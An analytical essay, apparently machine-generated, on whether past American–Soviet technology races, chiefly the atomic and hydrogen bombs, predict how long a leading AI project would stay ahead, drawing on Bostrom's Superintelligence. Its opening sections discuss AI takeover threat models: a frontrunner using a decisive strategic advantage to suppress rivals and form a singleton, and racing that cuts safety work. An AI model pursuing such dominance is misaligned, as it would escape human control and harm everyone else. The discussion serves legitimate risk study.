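# Past technology races as evidence for how long an AI leader stays ahead

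## What Superintelligence said about lead times

In a technology race, two or more organisations try to be first to build the same thing. Once one succeeds, the rest usually follow after an interval. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) took an interest in the length of that interval well before any AI system was worth racing to build, because two of their worries depend on it. A developer far ahead of everyone else might use its system to shut down all competition, and end up with more power than any company or state has held. A developer only slightly ahead may be passed by a less careful rival if it stops to check that its system is safe.

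Writers on AI lead times had no AI race to measure, so they looked at older technology races, mainly the American and Soviet contests over nuclear bombs, spaceflight and missiles. The best-known example is Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, discussed the question in part of his fifth chapter and concluded that lags of "a few months to a few years" are typical of strategically significant technology projects. He presented the historical evidence for this conclusion in fewer than three pages and some endnotes.

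### Lead, lag and takeoff

Bostrom calls the project ahead of all others the frontrunner. A rival's lag at capability c is t_R(c) − t_L(c), the time between the leader first reaching c, at t_L(c), and the rival reaching it, at t_R(c). Bostrom's six figures are all nearest-rival lags, meaning they measure the lag of whichever rival came second, which is the shortest lag in each race.

A lag can change from one capability to the next, and in a race that is still running it matters where the lag is measured. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models one leader and one follower in AI, distinguishes calendar lag from catch-up time. Calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. Catch-up time is how many months the leader could stop for, starting now, and still be ahead. It is shorter than calendar lag if the follower covers the ground between them faster than the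 leader did. Bostrom could subtract one date from the other because his races were over and both dates were on record.

A lead is dangerous in Bostrom's sense only if it gives the frontrunner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. According to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, he coined the phrase in *Superintelligence*. A project with such an advantage could suppress its competitors and form a "singleton", his term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the global level. Whether a lead is long enough to provide that advantage depends on how fast the technology improves while the lead lasts, so a four-month lead means little in a field that changes over decades.

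Bostrom therefore needed a view on how fast a takeoff would be, and he gives one in the fourth chapter. The takeoff begins when a system matches an ordinary human adult with access to the reference works and tools of 2014. It ends at strong superintelligence, a level vastly beyond the combined intellectual power of present-day humanity. In the chapter on leads, a fast takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, a slow one lasts many years or decades, and a medium one falls in between. The fourth chapter gives slightly different bounds, with minutes to days for a fast takeoff and decades to centuries for a slow one, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

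Bostrom also expected progress to speed up partway through the takeoff. He proposed that a system's intelligence rises at a rate equal to the design effort going into it ("optimization power") divided by its resistance to improvement ("recalcitrance"). At first people supply the effort. At the crossover, the system's own contribution exceeds that of its project and the outside world combined (O_system > O_project + O_world). After that, each gain in capability adds to the effort behind the next gain. Bostrom granted that nobody knew how recalcitrance would behave around this point, and he did not rule out a slow takeoff, but he thought a fast or medium one more likely.

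### The six American and Soviet lags

Bostrom collected dates for six technologies and ten countries, and used them to estimate how long the second superpower took to match the first. The years and lags below are his, and he calls the lags very approximate.

| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 (1955 by a stricter test) | 36 |
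| Satellite launch | 1958 | 1957 | 4 |
| Human launch | 1961 | 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) | 1959 | 1960 | 4 |
| Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV) | 1970 | 1975 | 60 |

An ICBM here means a deployed missile with a range of more than 5,000 kilometres. MIRV technology lets one missile carry several warheads, each with its own target.

The six lags have a mean of about 26 months and a median of 20, but no race had a lag close to either. Three of the lags are 1, 4 and 4 months, and the other three are 36, 49 and 60. The median is the midpoint of the 32-month gap between these clusters. Instead of "about two years", a forecaster would do better to take two numbers from this table, roughly three months and roughly four years, and ask which kind of race AI resembles.

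Even two clusters of three may overstate the evidence. The short lags all involve large rockets, and a country that can send a warhead across an ocean has most of what it needs to put a satellite or a person into orbit, so these cases are closer to one race observed at three points than to three separate races. The fission and fusion bombs are related in a similar way. The frontrunner also varied. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite and the first human, and the United States came first in the other four cases.

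Bostrom gives no exact dates or itemised sources for the six figures, saying only in an endnote that he estimated them from a variety of sources. His most important caveat, in the same note, is that the time gap is often somewhat arbitrary because it depends on how one defines "equivalent" capabilities. The fusion bomb is the clearest case. He lists 1953 as the Soviet date, but the 36-month lag fits only the 1955 test. He explains in another note that the 1953 device involved fusion reactions, but the 1955 device was the first "true" fusion bomb, with most of its power coming from fusion. Using the 1953 test instead reduces the lag to about nine months, the mean of the six lags to 21 months, and the median to six and a half months.

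The choice of technologies matters as much. Bostrom picked these six because the superpowers considered them strategically important, for military or symbolic reasons. In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace (2014) led an online reading group through the chapter and asked participants how useful bombs and space projects were for picturing what would happen with AI. Diego Caleiro answered that space projects were showy displays, like a peacock's tail, and that bombs and other weapons should take precedence as a comparison. Anyone who agrees and drops the two launch capabilities is left with leads of 4, 36, 49 and 60 months, with a median of 42.5. This defensible change to the reference class (the set of past cases used to estimate a new one) raises the median to about three and a half years, whereas a defensible change to the definition lowers it to half a year.

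The figures also reflect a third choice, which is to measure the leader's advantage only over the second country. Bostrom was asking how long the frontrunner is alone, so only the nearest rival counts. His table also covers eight other countries, and by his dates none was less than five years behind the leader in any of the six technologies. Britain tested a fission bomb in 1952 and a fusion bomb in 1957. France launched a satellite in 1965. China launched a person in 2003, 42 years after the superpowers, and the table shows no other country that had done so by the time he wrote. Measuring how long two powers kept a capability to themselves would therefore give leads of many years in all six technologies.

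Bostrom lists four things that helped followers catch up. In many cases the laggard's project benefited from espionage and from publicly available information. Seeing that an invention is feasible can also encourage others to develop it independently, and fear of falling behind can spur them on. Bostrom doesn't say how much each of the four contributed. A leader can guard its laboratories and hold back its papers, but it can hardly hide a nuclear explosion or a satellite passing overhead, so the demonstration effect and the fear both begin as soon as the leader succeeds in public. A project that succeeded in private would deny its rivals both, and none of the six races is evidence of how long the lag would be in that case.

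Bostrom argues that imitation works against the leader, but that a follower who drops too far behind may stop benefiting from it, as a racing cyclist who drops too far back loses the leader's slipstream. The leader may have moved to a new platform, where its newer ideas make no sense to anyone still using the old one, or may be strong enough to stop leaks and sabotage its rivals. Human organisations also lose secrets through people who are poached, bribed or disgruntled, and an AI system made of loyal parts would have no such people in it. In an endnote, he adds that an AI system at an early stage might be especially easy to steal, since it is software and fits on a portable drive. These arguments do not rest on the six lags, but they are reasons why an AI race might depart from them in either direction.

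### Older examples, and a floor under the lag

Before the six Cold War cases, Bostrom uses much older ones to argue that the gaps between technology leaders and their nearest followers have narrowed over history. China kept a monopoly on silk for more than two thousand years. Production may have begun around 3000 BC, and the state punished with death anyone who revealed the technique or exported silkworms. China kept the secret until about AD 300, when a Japanese expedition is supposed to have taken silkworm eggs and four young women who knew the craft, though Bostrom warns in a note that the story may be too good to be true. Byzantium followed in 522. Chinese potters were making porcelain by about AD 600, and Europeans mastered it only in the eighteenth century. Wheeled vehicles appeared in Europe and Mesopotamia around 3500 BC and reached the Americas only after Columbus.

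Bostrom also notes that humans took tens of thousands of years to spread over most of the globe, the Agricultural Revolution took thousands, the Industrial Revolution took hundreds, and information technology took decades. He concedes that these transitions may not be equally profound.

It is hard to dispute that lags have generally become shorter, but the examples measure different things. The silk lag came from secrecy enforced by the death penalty. Oceans slowed the spread of the wheel, but Bostrom also notes that pre-Columbian cultures had wheels on toys and probably lacked good draft animals to pull anything larger. The figures for the great revolutions measure how long they took to spread across the whole world, not how long one close rival took to catch up. An empire that knows it is in a race, has spies in the other camp and can build the same factories has little in common with a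 civilisation that has never heard of the leader. So the long early lags are weak evidence for long lags in AI. The narrowing trend is stronger evidence that information now travels faster than it is that two determined rivals will finish closer together than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1949.

Bostrom thought that globalisation and increased surveillance might shorten typical lags further, but he expected the average lag to have a lower bound unless the projects deliberately coordinated. This is because some projects will happen to have better researchers, leadership or infrastructure, and some will stumble on better ideas. If two projects follow different approaches and one works better, the rival may also need many months to switch to it, even if it can watch the frontrunner closely. In an endnote, he considered how the number of competitors would affect the gap between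 the first two, and expected only a handful of serious contenders.

In the comments under Grace's post, a user called Larks could not see why switching should take so long. A rival with access to the leader's code could run it as soon as it noticed the leader running it, and a rival with spies that good would probably be a government with enough staff to reverse-engineer the technology. Daniel Filan replied that the rival might take a while to accept that its own technology was not going to win, and that the code might depend on computing resources the rival did not have. The length of the delay depends largely on what "closely monitor" includes. If the rival sees only results, the many months Bostrom describes are plausible. If it has a working copy of the program and similar machines, most of that delay would disappear, leaving only the time needed to make a decision.

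The Cold War table does not settle this, because bombs and missiles need factories as well as knowledge. Bostrom recognized this and looked for cases closer to AI. He mentioned public-key cryptography, a mathematical invention that required no new physical facilities, which British government cryptographers had discovered some years before academics did. He thought large software projects might be closer still, but he had no figures for the lags between them, because developers release software in small instalments and the functions of competing systems are often not directly comparable. Grace picked this up and included the size of the gaps between modern software projects in her questions for further research.

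### Lags against takeoff speeds

Bostrom wanted to use the history to compare the lag between the frontrunner and its nearest rival with the length of the takeoff. If the lag is longer than the takeoff, the frontrunner reaches strong superintelligence before the rival's takeoff begins. If the lag is shorter, their takeoffs overlap.

All six lags are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. From this, and from his reasons for expecting a minimum lag, Bostrom concludes that two projects are highly unlikely to go through a fast takeoff at the same time. He concludes that projects might or might not overlap in a medium takeoff, and that several would very probably overlap in a slow one.

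The precedents add little to the verdicts on fast and slow takeoffs. With a takeoff of two weeks, all six lags put the rival out of the running, but almost any lag a historian could find would do the same. That verdict follows mostly from the definition of "fast". A takeoff of ten years gives the opposite result just as easily. The medium case is the only one in real doubt, and there the six lags split evenly. With a takeoff of one year, lags of 36, 49 and 60 months would leave the frontrunner alone, and lags of 1, 4 and 4 months would not. "Either way" is an accurate reading of that evidence, which leaves the medium case about as uncertain as it was before.

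Bostrom writes that the outcome depends on how many projects finish the takeoff so close together in capability that none has a decisive strategic advantage. If a takeoff starts slowly and speeds up, the gap in capability widens even if the lag in months stays the same, just as the first of two cyclists pulls away after reaching the top of a hill and starting down the other side. In his example of a one-year takeoff, a six-month lead proves decisive. So even the cluster of short lags in his table doesn't guarantee a balanced outcome, because a short lag can still be decisive if the takeoff has the right shape. The Cold War offers no evidence about that shape.

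Bostrom argued that if takeoff were fast enough, a lead of a month or two would suffice. His argument relied more on the speed of takeoff than on the length of the lead, and he did not infer from the atomic bomb that an AI frontrunner would be years ahead.

### What a lead could be spent on

A leading project can use its lead to disable competing projects and form a singleton. In chapter 14, Bostrom discusses another use of a lead, which is to work on safety. In his terms, a race dynamic exists when one project fears being overtaken by another, even if the rival doesn't exist. He remarks that the Allies would probably not have built the atomic bomb as quickly if they hadn't mistakenly believed that Germany might be close to it. How far competitors put speed before safety depends partly on how close the race is.

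Bostrom describes a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first superintelligence, and each decides how much to invest in safety. A team's performance is its capability, which includes luck, minus a penalty for its precautions, and the team with the highest performance wins. If all teams are equally capable, the one that takes the fewest precautions wins, so in equilibrium no team invests in safety. When teams differ in capability, and capability matters more relative to the penalty for precautions, a team gains less from taking extra risk because doing so is unlikely to change the order of the race. A team that knows it has a clear lead also gains less from extra risk, since it has some margin for additional precautions.

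A team that learns how far behind it is has a reason to cut corners on safety. In the models Bostrom cites, the expected danger rises on balance as teams learn more about one another's capability. It also rises with the number of teams, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by taking risks. To use a long lead safely, then, a team should know that it is ahead, and its rivals should preferably not know that they are behind.

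The reading group found some weak points in the model. *Superintelligence 28*, the instalment on this chapter, notes that if precautions had only downsides, nobody would invest in safety even without competition. A team that wins with a dangerous system may lose everything, so it should often accept a lower chance of winning in return for a safer system. The realistic prediction is therefore some investment in safety, but less than one would want. Miles Brundage, who contributed a comment to the same post, doubted that safety and capability trade off so cleanly. Customers may reward careful firms, and systems that work closely with people may need to be safe in order to be useful. If he is right, the length of a lead affects safety less than Bostrom feared.

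The book's most extreme example of using a lead involves whole brain emulation, the detailed copying of a human brain into software. In this scenario, a project achieves emulation six months before anyone else, and its first emulations are cooperative, patient and concerned about safety. Running at 100,000 times human speed, they would have fifty thousand subjective years to work out how to build safe AI before other emulations appeared. This shows why Bostrom could regard six months, which is near the low end of his historical range, as potentially ample. That conclusion depends on whether such fast and trustworthy emulations exist at the start of the lead.

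A visible lead can also provoke an attack. In a winner-takes-all contest between states, a project that sees itself falling behind might launch a desperate strike, and a frontrunner that expects this might strike first. A longer lead gives the laggard more time to act.

### Who cited the precedents afterwards

Very few later works use the bomb or the missile as evidence that an AI leader would be years ahead, even though people often repeat that early writers expected such a lead. Grace summarised the chapter accurately, giving a gap of "a few months to a few years". In the same post, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued against expecting a decisive lead at all. He wrote that new technologies usually spread worldwide, or in wartime stay within one country or coalition, and that a small group will normally sell or share what it has. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion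 dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. His objection is to the size of the advantage, so a longer lag would answer it only if productivity rose steeply during it.

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) is the clearest case of using a precedent to support a lead of years. Kokotajlo argues that the leading AI project might build up a lead of 0.3 to 3 years, noting that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb. But his scenario has a lead of only one year, which narrows to six months.

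Others have used the American nuclear monopoly to assess how much advantage a lead gives, and they disagree. Christiano, in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, considered a four-year lead in nuclear weapons a decisive strategic advantage and guessed that two years would not have been enough. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) cites Bostrom's chapter for the time a rival needs to switch approaches, but treats the nuclear case as a warning, arguing that the gap between the United States and the Soviet Union was too small to give the Americans a dominant position. Both take the length of the monopoly as given, and neither offers it as a forecast for AI.

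More recent arguments for racing rely on how fast AI could improve. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". His own essay, *The Free World Must Prevail*, uses nuclear weapons as a measure of the military advantage that superintelligence would confer. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, starts from a small initial lead that could expand rapidly once one side automates AI research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues instead that a decisive advantage may require a substantial lead, which may be hard to get. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes a starting value of six months for its follower.

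## The atomic bomb: a lag of 49 months

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. The Soviet Union exploded its own on 29 August 1949, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. This lag of 49 months is the second longest of Bostrom's six. The Soviet project became large only after the American project had finished, so the two countries were not making comparable efforts at the same time.

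An atomic bomb works by fission, in which a neutron splits a heavy atomic nucleus and releases energy and more neutrons, which split further nuclei in a chain reaction. Two materials were practical for a bomb, uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it takes vast factories. Plutonium forms in a nuclear reactor that runs on natural uranium, and chemists can then extract it. The first Soviet bomb used plutonium. To build it, the Soviet Union had to commit to the project, find uranium, run reactors, extract the plutonium and make an "implosion" weapon, in which explosives squeeze the plutonium until it detonates.

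### A late decision

Soviet physicists understood the theory early. The historian David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, described their work in *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. By 1941, two of them, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, had calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile material. The German invasion that June nearly stopped the research.

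In the autumn of 1941 a spy in London sent Moscow the findings of the MAUD committee, a group of British physicists who had concluded that a bomb was possible within a few years. Moscow did nothing with them. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a small research project on 28 September 1942, the same month that the American effort received top priority and General Leslie Groves took charge of it. The American project then grew much faster. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Toby Ord, 2022) puts peak American employment at a little over 125,000 people, in June 1944. In May 1945 Beria and Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific director, were asking for another 400 people.

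On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that made the bomb the Soviet state's highest priority. Ord compares a government's position before that date to an auction in which every bidder pays and the losers get nothing, because a government could spend a fortune and still have no weapon if the sum was too small. The American success removed that risk. Soviet agents had been reporting for four years that a bomb was feasible, but only a public explosion made Stalin act on their reports.

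The late decision accounts for most of the lag, as a comparison of three stages makes clear.

| Stage | United States | Soviet Union | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-priority commitment | September 1942 | August 1945 | 35 |
| First working reactor | December 1942 | December 1946 | 48 |
| First bomb test | July 1945 | August 1949 | 49 |

The Soviet Union committed to building a bomb 35 months after the United States did, and then took 13 months longer to build its first reactor. Going from the reactor to a bomb took the Soviet Union 32 months and the United States 31. In total, the Soviet Union took 48 months from commitment to test, compared with 34 for the United States, even though it had stolen the American design.

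### Uranium and plutonium

Most of the 13 months went on getting uranium. According to Holloway, the Soviet Union did not know in August 1945 where it would find any. Few people had looked for the metal because few had wanted it, and Groves had set out to buy what they had found. The historian Michael Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that Groves's purchasing trust held 97% of the world's known uranium, mostly from the Belgian Congo. Ord's figure is about 90% of the high-grade ore. Donald Steury (2005) writes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that American ore could be at least half uranium by weight, while the Soviet Union often had to use ore containing 1 or 2%.

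The Soviet project overcame its uranium shortage with supplies from Germany. In 1945 a Soviet mission found about 100 tons of uranium oxide in the town of Neustadt, and Kurchatov estimated that this find saved a year in building the experimental reactor. American troops removed another 1,000 tons from land that was about to pass to Soviet occupation. In 1946 Soviet prospectors identified large deposits in the Erzgebirge, the mountains on the southern edge of the Soviet zone. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the Soviet project, about half of them mining or searching for uranium.

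A working experimental reactor produces very little plutonium. For a bomb, the Soviet Union needed a much larger production reactor and a chemical plant to process its output. The Wikipedia article *Soviet atomic bomb project* dates the start of the production reactor to mid-1948 and the first plutonium metal to mid-1949. Holloway recalls that the operators had to shut this reactor down for a year, though these dates leave room for only part of that. The bomb followed within about three months of the first metal. The test shocked the Americans by coming early, but the bomb's builders considered it well behind schedule, since Kurchatov had first promised a bomb for 1947 and Beria had to write to Stalin to explain the delay.

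The uranium-235 route would have been even slower, because Soviet plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Holloway believes that if they had produced it sooner, the first Soviet bomb would have been a simpler gun-type weapon, which fires one piece of uranium into another.

American spending followed the same pattern. In Ord's breakdown of the costs, the uranium plants at Oak Ridge accounted for 60%, the plutonium works at Hanford for 20%, and the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs, for 4%. Ord warns that cost understates how hard the design was, because people able to do it were scarce at any price. He distinguishes "insight", which a handful of gifted people can supply, from "grind", which takes money and labour. A follower that gets the insight from spies still has to do the grind.

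### What the spies supplied

Spies gave the Soviet Union 10,000 typewritten pages of information on the bomb project, according to a Soviet estimate that Ord cites. The two best sources on the weapon itself were physicists at Los Alamos. Theodore Hall, an American, described the implosion bomb and methods of purifying plutonium in October 1944. Klaus Fuchs, a German who had joined the British project, worked at Los Alamos from August 1944 and handed over a very detailed account of the bomb in October 1945. Historians are still identifying other spies. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that Oscar Seborer passed on information about the design between 1944 and 1946.

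So the lag for the design was about three months, counting from the American test to Fuchs's report, and Hall's description arrived before the test. Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose to copy the American plutonium bomb because they were under pressure to work quickly. They had the design for almost four years before they had the plutonium for it.

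The espionage that saved the most time may have been earlier intelligence about reactors. Soviet physicists had considered only reactors that mix uranium uniformly with a moderator, the substance that slows neutrons. They had correctly calculated that such a reactor would need enriched uranium, which they could not make. In March 1943 they learned from spies, perhaps from Fuchs, that reactors could run on natural uranium and would also produce plutonium, a bomb material they had not known about. They almost immediately worked out that the uranium should be arranged in a lattice of separate lumps.

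The United States also gave some help openly. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a reader's notes on Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, stresses how much the Soviet Union received through Lend-Lease, the American programme of wartime supplies to allies. Ord adds that Soviet officials used it to request a kilogram of purified uranium, and that the Americans sent some but deliberately made it impure. In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project that omitted implosion and certain other secrets. The second printing dropped a sentence about reactor poisoning, a fault that can stop a reactor. Soviet readers compared the two printings line by line and learned from the deletion that the subject was important.

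Estimates of how much time the spies saved are fairly close together. Ord gives one to two years as the common range. William Burr (2009), introducing a collection of declassified documents, also gives a year or two, and the Federation of American Scientists gives about two years. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book, gives 1951 or 1952 as the best estimate for a Soviet bomb without intelligence from the West. By these estimates, the lag without spies would have been between five and a little over seven years.

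Nobody can test a judgement of this kind, but there are reasons to lean towards the lower end. Rhodes, whom Ord cites for the two-year figure, bases it mainly on the Soviet Union hearing about plutonium in March 1943 instead of August 1945. But in 1943 the Soviet project had only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff, and a couple of tonnes of uranium when a graphite reactor needed about 50, so it could not have made full use of a two-year head start. Kurchatov also had to hide where his information came from, so he presented it to colleagues as suggestions and let them redo the research. If Kurchatov was right about the uranium oxide from Neustadt, that single store saved about as much time as the low estimate for the entire spy network.

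Key ideas leaked to the Soviet Union between about two months and two years after the American and British projects had them. Ord therefore expects that a leading AI project with the security of Los Alamos would have rivals close behind it and almost no time to spare for safety work. The history of the bomb supports his view about ideas, but it supports the same view about finished systems only if rivals can also get the physical means to build them, which in AI are mainly chips.

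### How Americans forecast the Soviet date

During the monopoly, American officials and scientists badly wanted to know how long it would last. They had to consider one adversary and one technology, which they had already built. The forecasts below are from Gordin's essay, except the CIA's, which its director sent to President Truman in *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948).

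| Forecaster | When | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 6 years | 2 years too late |
| Leslie Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, if the Soviet Union worked in complete secrecy | 11 to 16 years too late |
| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | Perhaps 2 years | 20 months too early |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 5 years | About 2 years too late |
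| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | At least 4 years | About 3 years too late, or more |
| CIA | July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953, at the earliest mid-1950 | 4 years too late (10 months for the earliest date) |

Truman was more wrong than any of them. War on the Rocks reports that he thought the Soviet Union would never match the American achievement.

Gordin observes that people with more access to secrets tended to predict a longer wait for a Soviet bomb, and that the shorter estimates were closer. Groves knew more than anyone. He was an engineer who had just built an industry from nothing, and he thought poorly of Soviet engineers. He also knew that he controlled nearly all the known uranium, which most forecasters did not know. Many of the physicists had met their Soviet counterparts before the war and rated them highly. They also thought physics was the hard part of building a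 bomb, so they expected good physicists to have one soon.

The physicists' forecast was better than their reasoning for it. Gordin points out that the obstacles Groves had named, such as scarce uranium and ruined industry, were the ones that delayed the Soviet project. But Groves mistakenly based his estimate on what the Soviet economy could manage under ordinary conditions. Stalin could put hundreds of thousands of people to work on one weapon, even though the country had just lost 26 or 27 million, and he could take factories from the countries his army occupied. Groves also seems to have made no allowance for spies, although he knew more than other forecasters about how deeply they had penetrated his project.

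Forecasters rarely specified what they were predicting. "Having the bomb" might mean knowing how to make one, testing one, or holding a stockpile with aircraft to deliver it. Gordin thinks this vagueness helped so many people agree on five years, for different and sometimes contradictory reasons. People who said five years in 1945 were also still saying five more years in 1947 and 1949. Senator Vandenberg avoided this problem by giving an upper limit. He wrote in April 1946 that the secret would probably last no more than five years, which proved correct.

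The CIA had scientists working full time on when the Soviet Union would have a bomb, but Steury's account shows that their estimates became less accurate. In October 1946 the agency expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947 it doubted that one could come before 1953. In July 1948 it judged mid-1953 the most probable date, and it repeated this estimate five days before the Soviet test. According to Burr, it gave the same estimate on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test.

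The analysts had trusted pre-war geological surveys, which indicated that the Soviet Union had too little uranium, and they continued to rely on them after noting good evidence to the contrary. In early 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported shipments of 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, when the whole United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use except in making uranium metal, and 30 tons was enough to make 60 tons of the metal.

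Their method would have given almost the right answer if they had known when the first Soviet reactor started. In June 1947 they assumed that the Soviet Union had at best a small test reactor, added the time the Americans had needed to get from that stage to a bomb, and got January 1950 as the earliest possible date. The reactor had in fact started in December 1946, and adding the same interval to that date gives July 1949. The close match is partly luck. Still, the episode suggests that forecasters can use the leader's pace to predict fairly well when a follower will reach the same milestone, but only if they know which stage the follower has reached, and that a secretive rival conceals this information.

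Stalin wanted the test kept secret to avoid spurring the Americans on, and they might not have learned of it for a long time. They found out because an Air Force plane flying between Japan and Alaska picked up radioactive dust on 3 September 1949. The flight was part of a detection network that had been running routinely only since that spring.

### Germany, the rival that was not close

The Americans had at first been racing Germany. They had reason to fear a German bomb, because Germany had a secret project under its war office by the spring of 1939, earlier than any other power, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the greatest living physicists, worked on it. But the fear turned out to be wrong. Holloway cites an estimate of about 1,000 people in the whole German effort. When Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked Heisenberg in 1942 what he needed, Heisenberg named such a small sum that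 Speer concluded the physicists were not serious.

Technical errors also slowed the German program. German scientists measured graphite wrongly and rejected it as a moderator, which left them dependent on heavy water, a rare form of water that came mainly from one plant in Norway. The Allies sabotaged the plant repeatedly. The Germans also arranged the uranium in layers for most of their experiments and did not try a lattice, which worked better, until February 1945. Steury writes that Heisenberg was on the verge of building a bomb when the Americans captured him, but this is hard to reconcile with Ord's account that the German reactor never quite sustained a chain reaction. Germany surrendered in May 1945 without reaching that stage, which the Americans had reached 29 months earlier.

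Ord finds it surprising that the Americans and the British did so little spying on the German project until late in the war, even though fear of it had driven their own. With better intelligence, they might have learned that they were far ahead. Because they did so little to check, the mistaken fear that Bostrom remarked on lasted for most of the war.

### What the monopoly was worth

The United States had very few bombs. It exploded three in the summer of 1945, one as a test and two over Japan. Carnegie Quarterly gives a stockpile of 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948. Stalin learned from Fuchs's reports that the number was small, and he did not think that so few bombs seriously threatened a country the size of the Soviet Union.

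American officials hoped to use the monopoly in negotiations. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, thought it would put pressure on the Soviet Union, but the government never worked out a clear plan for using the bomb to win concessions. Stalin expected threats and decided the best defence was to show no fear. He took a hard line over Berlin and Eastern Europe, and in 1948, while the United States still had its monopoly, he blockaded West Berlin. He also judged that the Americans, who were sending their soldiers home, would not start a war. Holloway believes the bomb gained the United States little in these years and helped break up the wartime alliance.

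The monopoly may have restrained Stalin in one respect. Burr writes that having the bomb emboldened him to support the North Korean invasion of the South in 1950, which suggests he had been more cautious without it. But Holloway concludes from the secrecy around the Soviet test that Stalin still did not feel secure after it.

People disagree about whether the United States could have done more with its lead. John von Neumann, a mathematician who had helped design the implosion bomb, wanted a preventive war against the Soviet Union before it had atomic bombs. Christiano considers the four-year lead decisive and thinks the Americans chose not to exploit it. Critics reply that a few dozen bombs could not have disabled a country that had survived the German invasion, and that the slow propeller-driven bombers carrying them would have had to get past jet fighters.

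The critics have the stronger argument about the years of the monopoly. Holloway describes a later study at the Russian weapons laboratory, which found that the United States could not have won a war against the Soviet Union even with the roughly 1,000 fission bombs it had in 1953. The study found that by 1957, with about 5,000 weapons, including hydrogen bombs, the United States could have turned the country into a radioactive desert. A Russian laboratory may not be neutral, but the numbers make its conclusion plausible. If it is right, the monopoly ended years before the American stockpile was large enough to decide a war.

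That was hard to see at the time. In July 1948, an American planner who believed the CIA would have expected the monopoly to last about five more years, long enough to build a large arsenal, but it ended 13 months later.

The Soviet Union then faced the same problem. According to Burr, it had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. The United States had a handful in 1946. The lag would therefore be longer than 49 months if measured by usable arsenals instead of first tests, probably by a year or more.

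### The later entrants

Britain tested its first bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Counting in whole years from 1945, their lags are 7, 15 and 19 years, compared with 4 for the Soviet Union. The average for all four followers is about 11 years. This group lag (the average delay of a class of followers) is nearly three times the nearest-rival lag that Bostrom used.

Britain's date is the most instructive, because Britain had lawful access to much of what the Soviet Union had to steal and still finished three years after the Soviet Union. In 1941 British physicists were ahead of the Americans on theory, and their report pushed the American project forward. British scientists also worked at Los Alamos during the war. But as well as knowledge, a government needs the will and the resources to build the plants. Stalin had more will than anyone and could commandeer the resources.

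Even the average of 11 years leaves out the countries that never finished a bomb. Ord counts five powers that worked on one during the Second World War: the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union, Germany and Japan. Germany and Japan lost the war before they got far, and neither has built a bomb since, so their lags have no end date and cannot be averaged. Gordin notes that no country has built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project did, even though more information about how to make one became public with each decade.

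## The hydrogen bomb: nine months or three years

The first Soviet atomic bomb was a copy of an American one, so nobody doubted that the two countries had reached the same capability. There is less agreement about when the Soviet Union matched the American hydrogen bomb. The United States tested its first hydrogen device, Mike, on 1 November 1952. The Soviet Union announced a hydrogen bomb after a test on 12 August 1953, nine months later, but American experts usually deny that this was a "true" hydrogen bomb. They count the Soviet test of 22 November 1955 instead, which makes the lag three years. Bostrom's figure of 36 months is also based on the 1955 test, although his table gives the year as 1953.

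### Layers and stages

In fusion, light atomic nuclei join and release energy. The usual fuels are deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. They need an enormous temperature to fuse, which a bomb designer can get only from a fission explosion, and they fuse much faster if compressed first. Every hydrogen bomb therefore contains an atomic bomb, and designs differ mainly in what compresses the fuel.

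The Soviet designers called their 1953 bomb, officially the RDS-6s, the Sloika, after a layered pastry. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) describes a core of uranium-235 inside alternating layers of uranium and solid fusion fuel, with chemical explosives compressing the whole ball from outside. The bomb yielded 400 kilotons of TNT, about 20 times as much as the Nagasaki bomb. Chemical explosives are too weak to compress a large mass of fuel properly, so the design could not be scaled up much further.

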